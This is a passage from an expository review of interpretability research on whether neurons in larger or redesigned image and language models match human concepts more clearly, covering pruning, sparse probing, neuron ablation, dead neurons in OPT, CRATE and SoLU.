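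One possible reason is that members of a class can look very different. Two photographs of a restaurant may share few colours or shapes, and an image-similarity model could score them as no more similar than two random indoor scenes. If the later layers of accurate networks contain more units that respond to such classes, their MIS could fall while their aligned share rises. Alternatively, the final function, which turns class scores into probabilities, may make the weakest images nearly indistinguishable. Scoring the same units with human participants would help decide between the two explanations.

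Von Rad and Seuffert also found high MIS in networks from which they had removed many weights without retraining. These networks had an accuracy of about 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A unit that responds to blue can keep doing so even if later layers no longer process its signal correctly. High MIS therefore does not mean that the network uses a unit correctly, or at all.

Extra units can improve interpretability when they provide new axes for the same activations. Zimmermann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a ResNet-50 layer whose units had an average MIS of 0.854. With ten times as many features as the layer had units, the average rose to as much as 0.922. They saw no strong benefit on a GoogLeNet layer that already scored 0.912. The ResNet-50 layer evidently contained clearer features that did not line up with single units. Making a network larger does not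 bring the same gain, possibly because ordinary training lacks the autoencoder's penalty, which keeps most features inactive.

### Removing weights from one network

Pruning removes weights from a trained network, so researchers can vary the number of parameters within a single architecture. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) considered whether surplus weights might obscure the concepts a network has learned, help it keep concepts in separate units, or have neither effect.

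They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet from three random starting points and pruned each network in rounds. In each round, they removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training and trained the network again. (The paper describes the removed weights as those with the highest magnitudes, which appears to be a slip, since the method it cites removes the smallest.) Pruning removed no units, so the number that could match a concept did not change. After each round, they ran Network Dissection on 2,048 units in the last group of layers, with an IoU cutoff of 0.05.

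Accuracy, the number of concept-aligned units and the number of unique detectors all stayed about the same through eight rounds of pruning, which left 16.8% (0.8⁸) of the weights. With further pruning, all three began to decline. Detectors of objects and scenes varied more between rounds than detectors of simpler concepts and were more likely to disappear at the end.

With 89% of the weights pruned, nearly 80% of the units that had matched a concept still matched one, and about 70% of these matched the same concept as before, so roughly 56% of the original detectors kept their concept. Frankle and Bau do not report how many would have kept it if they had reset and retrained the network without pruning, so it is unclear how many of the changes came from pruning.

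Model size can mean the number of units or the number of weights. A ResNet-50 with only a sixth of its weights has the same number of units as the full network and about the same number of detectors, so the number of detectors evidently does not depend on the number of weights as such. Kong and colleagues added neurons while holding the number of weights fixed and found less interference between features. If size does make units cleaner, the cause is more likely to be the number of units than the number of weights.

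However, a pruned network differs from a small network trained from the start, because pruning keeps the weights that mattered in a large network, and retraining begins from the weights that network had early in training. The pruned ResNet-50 may have its detectors only because the full one learned them first.

Von Rad and Seuffert pruned another network, GoogLeNet, and used another measure, MIS. Depending on the version, they removed single weights, whole channels, or input connections to channels. After retraining, a version with 80% of its parameters removed reached 70.5% accuracy, slightly more than the original. The correlation between the share of parameters removed and average MIS was 0.092, so pruning made units neither clearly easier nor clearly harder to interpret. However, the correlation combines networks pruned in different ways, and removing channels changes the number of units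 while removing single weights does not. These two methods could have opposite effects that partly cancel.

### Other measures and larger transformers

Large networks look better on other measures. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* reports that wider and more accurate networks tend to have more specialised units that respond to one concept, while VGG-16 has several polysemantic ones. It also compares two ResNet-50s of equal size. The less accurate one had a unit for mop-like textures, which it used to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The more accurate one had a separate unit for the dog.

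The work scores units on clarity and polysemanticity. Clarity is the average similarity, measured with a model such as CLIP, between all pairs of the images that activate a unit most strongly. To score polysemanticity, the work splits these images into two groups with a clustering algorithm and subtracts the similarity between the group averages from 1.

Clarity and polysemanticity together can distinguish units that a single score would not. For example, if a unit's 30 strongest images are 15 dogs and 15 cars, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and 0.2 between them, its clarity is 0.49 and its polysemanticity is 0.75. If another unit's 30 images all have a similarity of 0.49 to one another, its clarity is also 0.49, but splitting the images into two groups of 15 gives a polysemanticity of only 0.07. The first unit mixes two concepts, while the second may respond to one broad or abstract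 concept, and either could have a low MIS.

The conflict with the ranking by MIS may also come from the images. *SemanticLens* crops each photograph to the part that activates the unit, while MIS compares whole photographs. If accurate networks have more units that respond to small details, cropping would make these units look clearer. Computing MIS on cropped images would test this. The networks in the comparison differ in both width and accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate size any better than the correlation across 835 networks does.

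Within the ResNet family, however, the larger network could have more polysemantic units. *PURE* (2024) splits the images that activate each unit most strongly into two groups and measures how much more similar the images are within each group than before the split. A large gain in similarity suggests that the unit is polysemantic. The gains seemed smaller in ResNet-34, which has 512 units in the layer before the output, than in ResNet-101, which has 2,048. *PURE* leaves a proper comparison of architectures to future research.

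Clarity and polysemanticity do not require labelled concepts, so researchers can also apply them to newer vision transformers. *DUNE* (2026) applies them to DINOv2 ViT-B/14, a self-supervised transformer with about 86 million parameters, to compare methods for separating the concepts in polysemantic units. These results cover only one model size, so they do not show how the scores change with size. DINOv2 comes in four sizes, from about 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Scoring the original units of all four would test the effect of size over a much wider range than the nine-network study did.

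## Size of language models

Language models cover a much wider range of sizes than image networks. The largest discussed here has 66 billion parameters, more than 700 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, the largest network in the nine-network human study. An effect of size that is too small for people to detect in image networks might therefore be detectable in language models.

### Explanation scores of larger models

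Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe neurons in language models of different sizes. The descriptions' scores "plummet" as the explained model grows, according to Atkinson and Feucht. OpenAI suggests that this may be because later layers are harder to explain. Most neurons in GPT-2 XL scored low, and Atkinson and Feucht report that a score of 0.718 is better than roughly 98.5% of them.

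If so, the effect of size could really be an effect of depth. If the average score were 0.30 in each of a model's first 12 layers and 0.10 in every later one, a 12-layer model would average 0.30 and a 48-layer model 0.15, even though the first 12 layers of both were equally easy to explain. But if the score depended on a layer's relative position, the two models would have the same average, and depth could not explain the drop. Comparing small and large models layer by layer would show which is closer to the truth.

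Low scores could also come from the descriptions. OpenAI points out that a short description may not capture what a neuron does. A neuron might respond to several unrelated concepts when the description names only one. Or the description might be too broad, such as "words in capital letters" for a neuron that is active only on constants in Python code.

The explanation score cannot tell these two cases apart. Take a neuron that is either on or off and responds to m unrelated concepts, all rare and equally common. If the description names one of them, the correlation between predicted and actual activations on ordinary text is about

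1 / √m

A neuron that responds to a single concept gets the same score as the polysemantic neuron if its description covers m concepts of that size. With m = 10, both score about 0.32. A larger model with narrower neurons could therefore have lower scores even if each neuron had only one meaning.

GPT-4's limits as an explainer account for some of the low scores. OpenAI found that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4, that more capable explainers got higher average scores, and that GPT-4 improved its explanations after generating possible counterexamples. However, these findings do not show that the explainer's mistakes lower scores more as the explained model grows. To test that, people could describe neurons from models of several sizes. If their scores fell as steeply with model size as GPT-4's, neurons in larger models would probably be harder to describe.

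Even a high score is weak evidence of what a neuron does in the model. Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons with confident descriptions causally represent the described concept, and found little or no evidence that they do.

### Sparse probing across seven sizes

Researchers can start with a concept and look for its neurons, instead of starting with a neuron and looking for a description. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) did this in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* with more than 100 concepts and seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a layer's activations whether a concept is present. A k-sparse probe can use at most k neurons, so if it works well with k = 1, a single neuron indicates the concept.

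The researchers reduced k from 256 to 1 and measured each probe's F1 score on new text:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's occurrences that the probe finds. Each model's score is that of its best layer.

On average, larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons, but this varied by concept. Representations of programming languages and facts about people became more concentrated as models grew, while those of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed. For some of the simplest features of text, the smallest models seemed to use the fewest neurons.

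Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations for these differences. Larger models learn rarer concepts that small models do not represent, and some of these concepts get their own neuron. They may also split a broad concept among several neurons. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a larger one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and shouting on the internet. A probe for capital letters would then need more neurons in the larger model, even though each neuron has a more specific meaning.

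Sparse probing also has more neurons to choose from in a larger model. The smallest model has about 12,000 MLP neurons and the largest about 524,000. If every neuron in both models had a 1 in 100,000 chance of matching a given concept well, the chance of finding at least one match would be 11% in the small model and 99.5% in the large one. Sparse probing is therefore more like a count of unique detectors than an aligned share. It can show that more concepts have a neuron of their own in a larger model, but not that a randomly chosen neuron is more likely to match a concept.

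A high F1 score does not prove that a neuron has only one meaning. One neuron scored above 0.95 as a detector of scientific paper titles, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are rare in the random text that made up most of the test's negative examples.

The problem was more severe in early layers. The researchers looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "prime factors", but not to their parts. Many neurons seemed almost perfect, but on a wider range of text they also responded to a large variety of unrelated phrases. No single neuron reliably detected "social security", but the sum of three neurons separated it almost perfectly from all other phrases the researchers observed, as superposition predicts. From the weights, Gurnee and colleagues estimate that superposition is much more common in the first quarter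 of the MLP layers than in the rest.

### Disabling the "French" neuron

The middle layers had neurons that seemed to represent a single concept, such as French text, code in the programming language Go, or patent documents. When Gurnee and colleagues set the French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model to zero, the model's loss on French text rose by 8%. Disabling a French neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model raised the loss by only 0.2%.

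Wang, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Emergence*, repeated this experiment with three Pythia models and again found a smaller effect in larger models. They took this as a hint that larger models have fewer monosemantic neurons, and proposed that this decrease is a key reason larger models perform better.

But a smaller loss does not imply that the neuron has more meanings. Between the smallest and largest of these models, the effect shrank by a factor of 40, while the number of neurons grew by a factor of about 43. The match is this close partly by luck, since each figure comes from one neuron and 0.2% is rounded. Still, we would expect a match if the French neuron's contribution were the same multiple of the average neuron's in both models.

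A model could also have several French neurons that do the same job. If n neurons contribute equally to a signal, disabling one removes 1/n of it. A 40-fold smaller effect would take forty such neurons if the loss rose in proportion to the missing signal, or six or seven if it rose with the square of the missing signal. All of them could respond only to French. A larger model might also use other layers to recognise French when one neuron is disabled.

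Results from Wang and colleagues support this view more than their own hypothesis. In all three models, disabling the French neuron greatly increased loss only on French text, so the neurons remained specific to French even where they mattered less. Disabling all of a model's French neurons together would show whether other copies compensate when one is disabled. Listing everything that activates each neuron would test whether it had acquired other meanings.

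It is hard to list every concept a neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues found that a neuron that responds to French text also responds to French names in other languages, and it is debatable whether this is a second meaning. A neuron could also respond to a concept so rare that a random sample of text never includes it.

### A score based on unusual activations

Wang and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no labels. Their Monosemantic Scale measures how far an activation z lies from the neuron's average:

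φ(z) = (z − z̄)² / S²

Here z̄ is the neuron's mean activation and S² is the variance of its activation. The idea is that a monosemantic neuron is rarely active, but when it is, its activation is far from the mean.

However, a neuron that is rarely active does not necessarily have one meaning. If an on/off neuron is active on a share p of inputs, its score when active is (1 − p)/p. A neuron that is active on 1% of inputs therefore scores 99, whether those inputs share one concept or cover ten unrelated ones.

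Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, used this score with labelled text to look for a trend across six sizes of Pythia model. They sampled 1,000 neurons from each model and used three sets of labels: natural languages, programming languages and sources of text. For each neuron, they found the label with the highest average score, then used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to compare the scores on inputs with that label to the scores on all inputs. This statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

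The statistic fell as the models grew, for all three sets of labels. The average score for each neuron's best label also fell. The researchers had first confirmed that φ distinguished neurons chosen by sparse probing from randomly chosen ones at every model size. These results are much broader evidence than the findings on a few French neurons.

The trend's meaning is less clear because both measures depend on the labels. The table gives an example with four invented on/off neurons and a dataset of nine equally common languages.

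| What activates the neuron | Average φ on its best language | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|
| every French input | 8 | 0.89 |
| one tenth of French inputs, all about law | 8.9 | 0.09 |
| every input in three of the languages | 2 | 0.67 |
| a third of inputs in every language, all about food | 1 | 0 |

The second neuron has a narrower meaning than the first, but its statistic is a tenth as high. Splitting concepts into narrower ones could therefore lower the statistic, but it would not lower the average score, which also fell in the Pythia models. Additional meanings would lower both measures, as the third neuron shows. The fourth neuron responds only to food, but it has the lowest values of all because food is not one of the labels.

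A larger model could get lower values simply because it has more neurons of the fourth kind. Suppose the smallest and largest Pythia models both have 100 neurons that each identify a language. A sample of 1,000 neurons would include about eight of them in the small model and usually none in the large one. The follow-up therefore shows that neurons in larger Pythia models respond less exclusively to these particular labels, but it does not establish that they respond to more concepts.

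Both papers also trained networks to suppress activations with a high φ and reported better performance. This supports the claim that such activations can be unhelpful but does not show that larger models naturally have fewer of them.

### A reply based on weights

Before the follow-up appeared, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, had argued that there is no consistent relation between size and monosemanticity. They used a measure that Gurnee and colleagues had derived from an idealised neuron. This neuron has to tell apart n features of which only one can be present at a time, and which are spread evenly around a circle. The product of its bias b and the length of its input weights w is then

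b · ‖w‖ = cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1)

The product is 0 for four features, −1 for six and about −6.5 for twelve, so a more negative value suggests that the neuron handles more features.

Among the Pythia models, the one with 410 million parameters looked more monosemantic than the one with 6.9 billion, as Wang and colleagues would predict. But the 1-billion model looked less monosemantic than the 1.4-billion one. In the GPT-2 family, the models with 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters looked more monosemantic than the one with 355 million. GPT-Neo, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from another family, scored lower than all three.

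Yan and colleagues warn that comparisons between models may be unreliable because their training data and methods differ. This applies to GPT-Neo and GPT-2 but less to the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text. The reversal between the 1-billion and 1.4-billion Pythia models is therefore more interesting. But real features need not lie evenly around a circle, so the product of bias and weights could change for reasons other than the number of features. The reply shows that the evidence available in 2024 did not support a general rule, but it does not refute the later result, which came from measuring activations.

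In the same paper, Yan and colleagues also tested how preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changes a given model. By the weight measure, it made the early layers of three GPT-2 models more monosemantic, but later layers less so. Llama-2-7B has no bias terms, so they instead measured how much its activations differed between inputs, using 1 minus their cosine similarity, and found that this difference also increased with preference training. But rotating a layer's axes leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so the Llama result shows that the model separates inputs better without showing that its individual neurons have clearer meanings.

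### Dead neurons and token detectors

The study with the largest models, *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), looked only at whether neurons were active. It covered the OPT family, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models set negative values to zero, so a neuron is either exactly zero or active. A neuron counted as dead if it stayed at zero across more than 20 million tokens of varied text.

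Larger models had more dead neurons. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and the remaining neurons there were active less often than in smaller models.

Many of these remaining neurons detected particular words. Voita and colleagues called a neuron a token detector if it responded to one to five tokens, was active at least 95% of the times those tokens appeared, and got at least 95% of its activations from them. This test is much stricter than requiring a high explanation score, because it limits both false alarms and misses. One neuron that passed responded to "weather" with and without a capital letter or a preceding space.

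The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, more than any smaller model. No layer detected more than about 1,500 different tokens, but the whole network detected over 10,000, because later layers mostly covered tokens that earlier ones had missed. More than 80% of the detectors also helped remove the detected token from the model's running representation, while promoting words that might come next.

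The number of token detectors grows with model size, but their share of neurons may not. In its standard design, OPT-66B has 64 layers of 36,864 neurons, about 2.4 million in total, so token detectors make up 0.23% of its neurons. The smallest OPT model has one sixty-fourth as many neurons, so the share is higher in OPT-66B only if the smallest model has fewer than 84 detectors.

Counting dead neurons can change which of two models has the higher share. The table compares two invented layers, one from a small model and one from a large model in which 70% of the neurons are dead.

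| | Neurons | Live neurons | Match a concept | Share of all neurons | Share of live neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 3,072 | 3,072 | 400 | 13% | 13% |
| Large model | 36,864 | 11,059 | 2,000 | 5.4% | 18% |

The small model has the higher share of concept-matching neurons among all neurons, but the large model has the higher share among live neurons. The first figure gives the chance that a randomly chosen neuron matches a concept. The second is more useful for understanding what the model computes because it excludes neurons that always output zero, which have no effect.

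Some of the "dead" neurons may just be very selective. A neuron that is active on one token in 100 million has about an 82% chance of showing no activation in 20 million tokens. But the OPT models were trained on 180 billion tokens, and at that rate the neuron would have been active 1,800 times during training. Counting it as dead could exclude a detector of one rare concept from both the matches and the live neurons.

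Voita and colleagues explain the pattern by the ratio of concepts to neurons. Early layers mostly process individual words and short phrases. There are relatively few of these, so a large model can have dedicated neurons for many of them. Later layers represent a far greater variety of meanings, which requires all their neurons.

This seems to conflict with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that early layers use the most superposition. Both could be right, since a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens is small compared with the number of possible phrases, and a layer might use separate neurons for common words but shared ones for phrases. The models also differ. Pythia uses GELU, which does not set negative values exactly to zero, and its largest tested version is about a tenth the size of OPT-66B. Counting token detectors in Pythia and testing compound words in OPT would show how much of the disagreement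 comes from the concepts tested and how much from the models.

The OPT model with 350 million parameters was an exception. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons were not specialised in the same way. It applies layer normalization after each attention and MLP block, while the other sizes apply it before. Voita and colleagues conclude that small design details like this can greatly affect how interpretable a model's parts are. A difference between a small and a large model is therefore weak evidence about the effect of size if their designs also differ.

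The evidence for the growth in dead neurons and token detectors comes only from OPT, and the evidence for the decline in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic comes only from Pythia. Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probing results also come only from Pythia, so their results and those of Wang and colleagues are not independent evidence about language models in general. Yan and colleagues compared several model families and found no consistent trend.

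### Changing the architecture at several sizes

If size has no reliable effect, the design of the layers may matter more. Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, tested this with CRATE, a transformer variant that replaces the usual MLP layer with one designed to reconstruct its input from as few active neurons as possible. The layer repeatedly adjusts the activations to reduce the reconstruction error, subtracts a small fixed amount from each and sets negative values to zero. A neuron therefore stays active only if it contributes enough to the reconstruction.

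Bai and Ma trained CRATE and GPT-2 models with 1 to 12 layers on the same text. They scored explanations with three methods and averaged each method's scores over each model's layers. "Top-and-random" uses the same mixture of excerpts as Bills and colleagues, "random-only" leaves out the top excerpts, and the Anthropic method uses shorter excerpts, which favours neurons that are rarely active. The first figure in each cell is for CRATE and the second for GPT-2. The scores appear to be correlations multiplied by 100.

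| Layers | Parameters (millions) | Top-and-random | Random-only | Anthropic method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 / 6.6 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 6.6 / 6.8 | 8.1 / 4.2 | 7.0 / 2.0 | 11.4 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 6.7 / 7.0 | 9.1 / 3.6 | 8.4 / 1.4 | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 55.9 / 81.1 | 8.0 / 5.4 | 6.4 / 3.1 | 10.4 / 8.5 |
| 12 | 81.2 / 123.6 | 6.8 / 6.3 | 5.1 / 2.7 | 8.9 / 8.7 |

GPT-2 scored higher than CRATE with one layer, and CRATE scored higher with every other number of layers. Bai and Ma see no consistent trend with the number of parameters. From one to two layers, GPT-2's top-and-random score fell by more than half, although the model grew by only 3%. From three to twelve layers, the model grew almost 18-fold and the score nearly doubled. The steep decline that Bills and colleagues found therefore doesn't hold at all sizes, but it could still begin at larger ones, because these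 models are much smaller than GPT-2 XL.

CRATE's advantage seems to shrink as the models grow. Its lead in the top-and-random score was 5.5 points with three layers, 2.6 with six and 0.5 with twelve. The lead also narrowed at each step with the other two methods. Three sizes are too few to predict whether it would disappear in a model the size of GPT-2 XL, particularly because the six-layer model's layers are also six times as wide as the three-layer model's.

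CRATE was worse than GPT-2 at predicting text. Bai and Ma argue that its weaker prediction does not explain its higher explanation scores, because a 12-layer CRATE had a higher loss and lower scores halfway through training than at the end. They also compare a CRATE and a GPT-2 with about 81 million parameters each. CRATE scored higher with all three methods, although it had 12 layers and GPT-2 had six.

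### Clearer neurons or hidden features

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues, 2025) changes how a transformer is trained but not its final architecture. At each training step, the model processes the text twice, once normally and once with only the k most relevant neurons and attention units in each layer switched on. Training reduces the sum of the two losses. After training, the researchers remove the selection mechanism, leaving an ordinary transformer.

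With k = 2, the mean explanation score rose from 0.41 to 0.46, and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.73 to 6.66. Across all the versions the researchers trained, perplexity rose by 13% to 22%. They tested only one model size, about 3 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, so they did not establish whether the method would help a larger model.

Ferrao and colleagues' 3-million-parameter model has a baseline score of 0.41, far above the scores of Bai and Ma's models, but its neurons are not necessarily much clearer. Ferrao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini instead of Mistral to write the descriptions, and the vocabulary of children's stories is easier to describe than that of general web text. Because of such differences, scores from separate studies cannot be combined into one curve of interpretability against size.

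Changing the activation function can also help. Anthropic's study *Softmax Linear Units* replaced the usual function with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Softmax turns the inputs of all neurons in a layer into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest inputs getting most of the total. Multiplying each input by its share gives the neuron's output. If two neurons have inputs of 4 and 1, their outputs are about 3.81 and 0.05, so the stronger one keeps nearly all of its signal. If both inputs are 4, each output is only 2. This multiplication therefore penalises spreading a feature over several neurons.

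Anthropic's researchers found in randomised, blinded tests that the SoLU activation function substantially raised the share of neurons that people could quickly match to a concept, with little or no loss of performance. OpenAI, using a different measure, also reports higher explanation scores after changing the activation function.

The Anthropic study cautions that SoLU may make some features clearer by hiding others, which then become even harder to find. In the example above, this could happen because the second neuron's output of 0.05 is small but not zero. A later layer could multiply it by 20 and recover the information, but someone who looks only at the strongest activations would miss it. The summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* reports that preventing superposition hurt performance, so the researchers partly allowed it again.

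A higher share of clear neurons could therefore coexist with the same amount of superposition, or more. To test this, researchers could measure how much performance drops when they remove a layer's weak activations. They could also check whether probes that use many neurons still find concepts that no single neuron matches.

### Recent work on larger models

Because of superposition, many researchers now study the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes these features as potentially more monosemantic than neurons. Many newer studies no longer score neurons, so it is harder to track how well neurons match human concepts as models grow.

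Some researchers have returned to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper by Arora, Wu and colleagues, traced circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a particular behaviour. It found that circuits made of MLP neurons could be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. A model's behaviour on a given task can therefore depend on relatively few neurons, even if those neurons have other meanings on other tasks. The result makes neurons more useful for tracing computations, but it does not measure what share of them match a concept.

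*Sparsely Gated Tiny Linear Experts* replaces each MLP layer with a very large set of single neurons, and the model selects a small number of them for each token. Models of this kind with up to 4 billion parameters were competitive with ordinary transformers at predicting text when both used the same amount of computation. The paper tested interpretability only in a small-scale case study, so the effect of model size on the interpretability of these neurons is still unknown.
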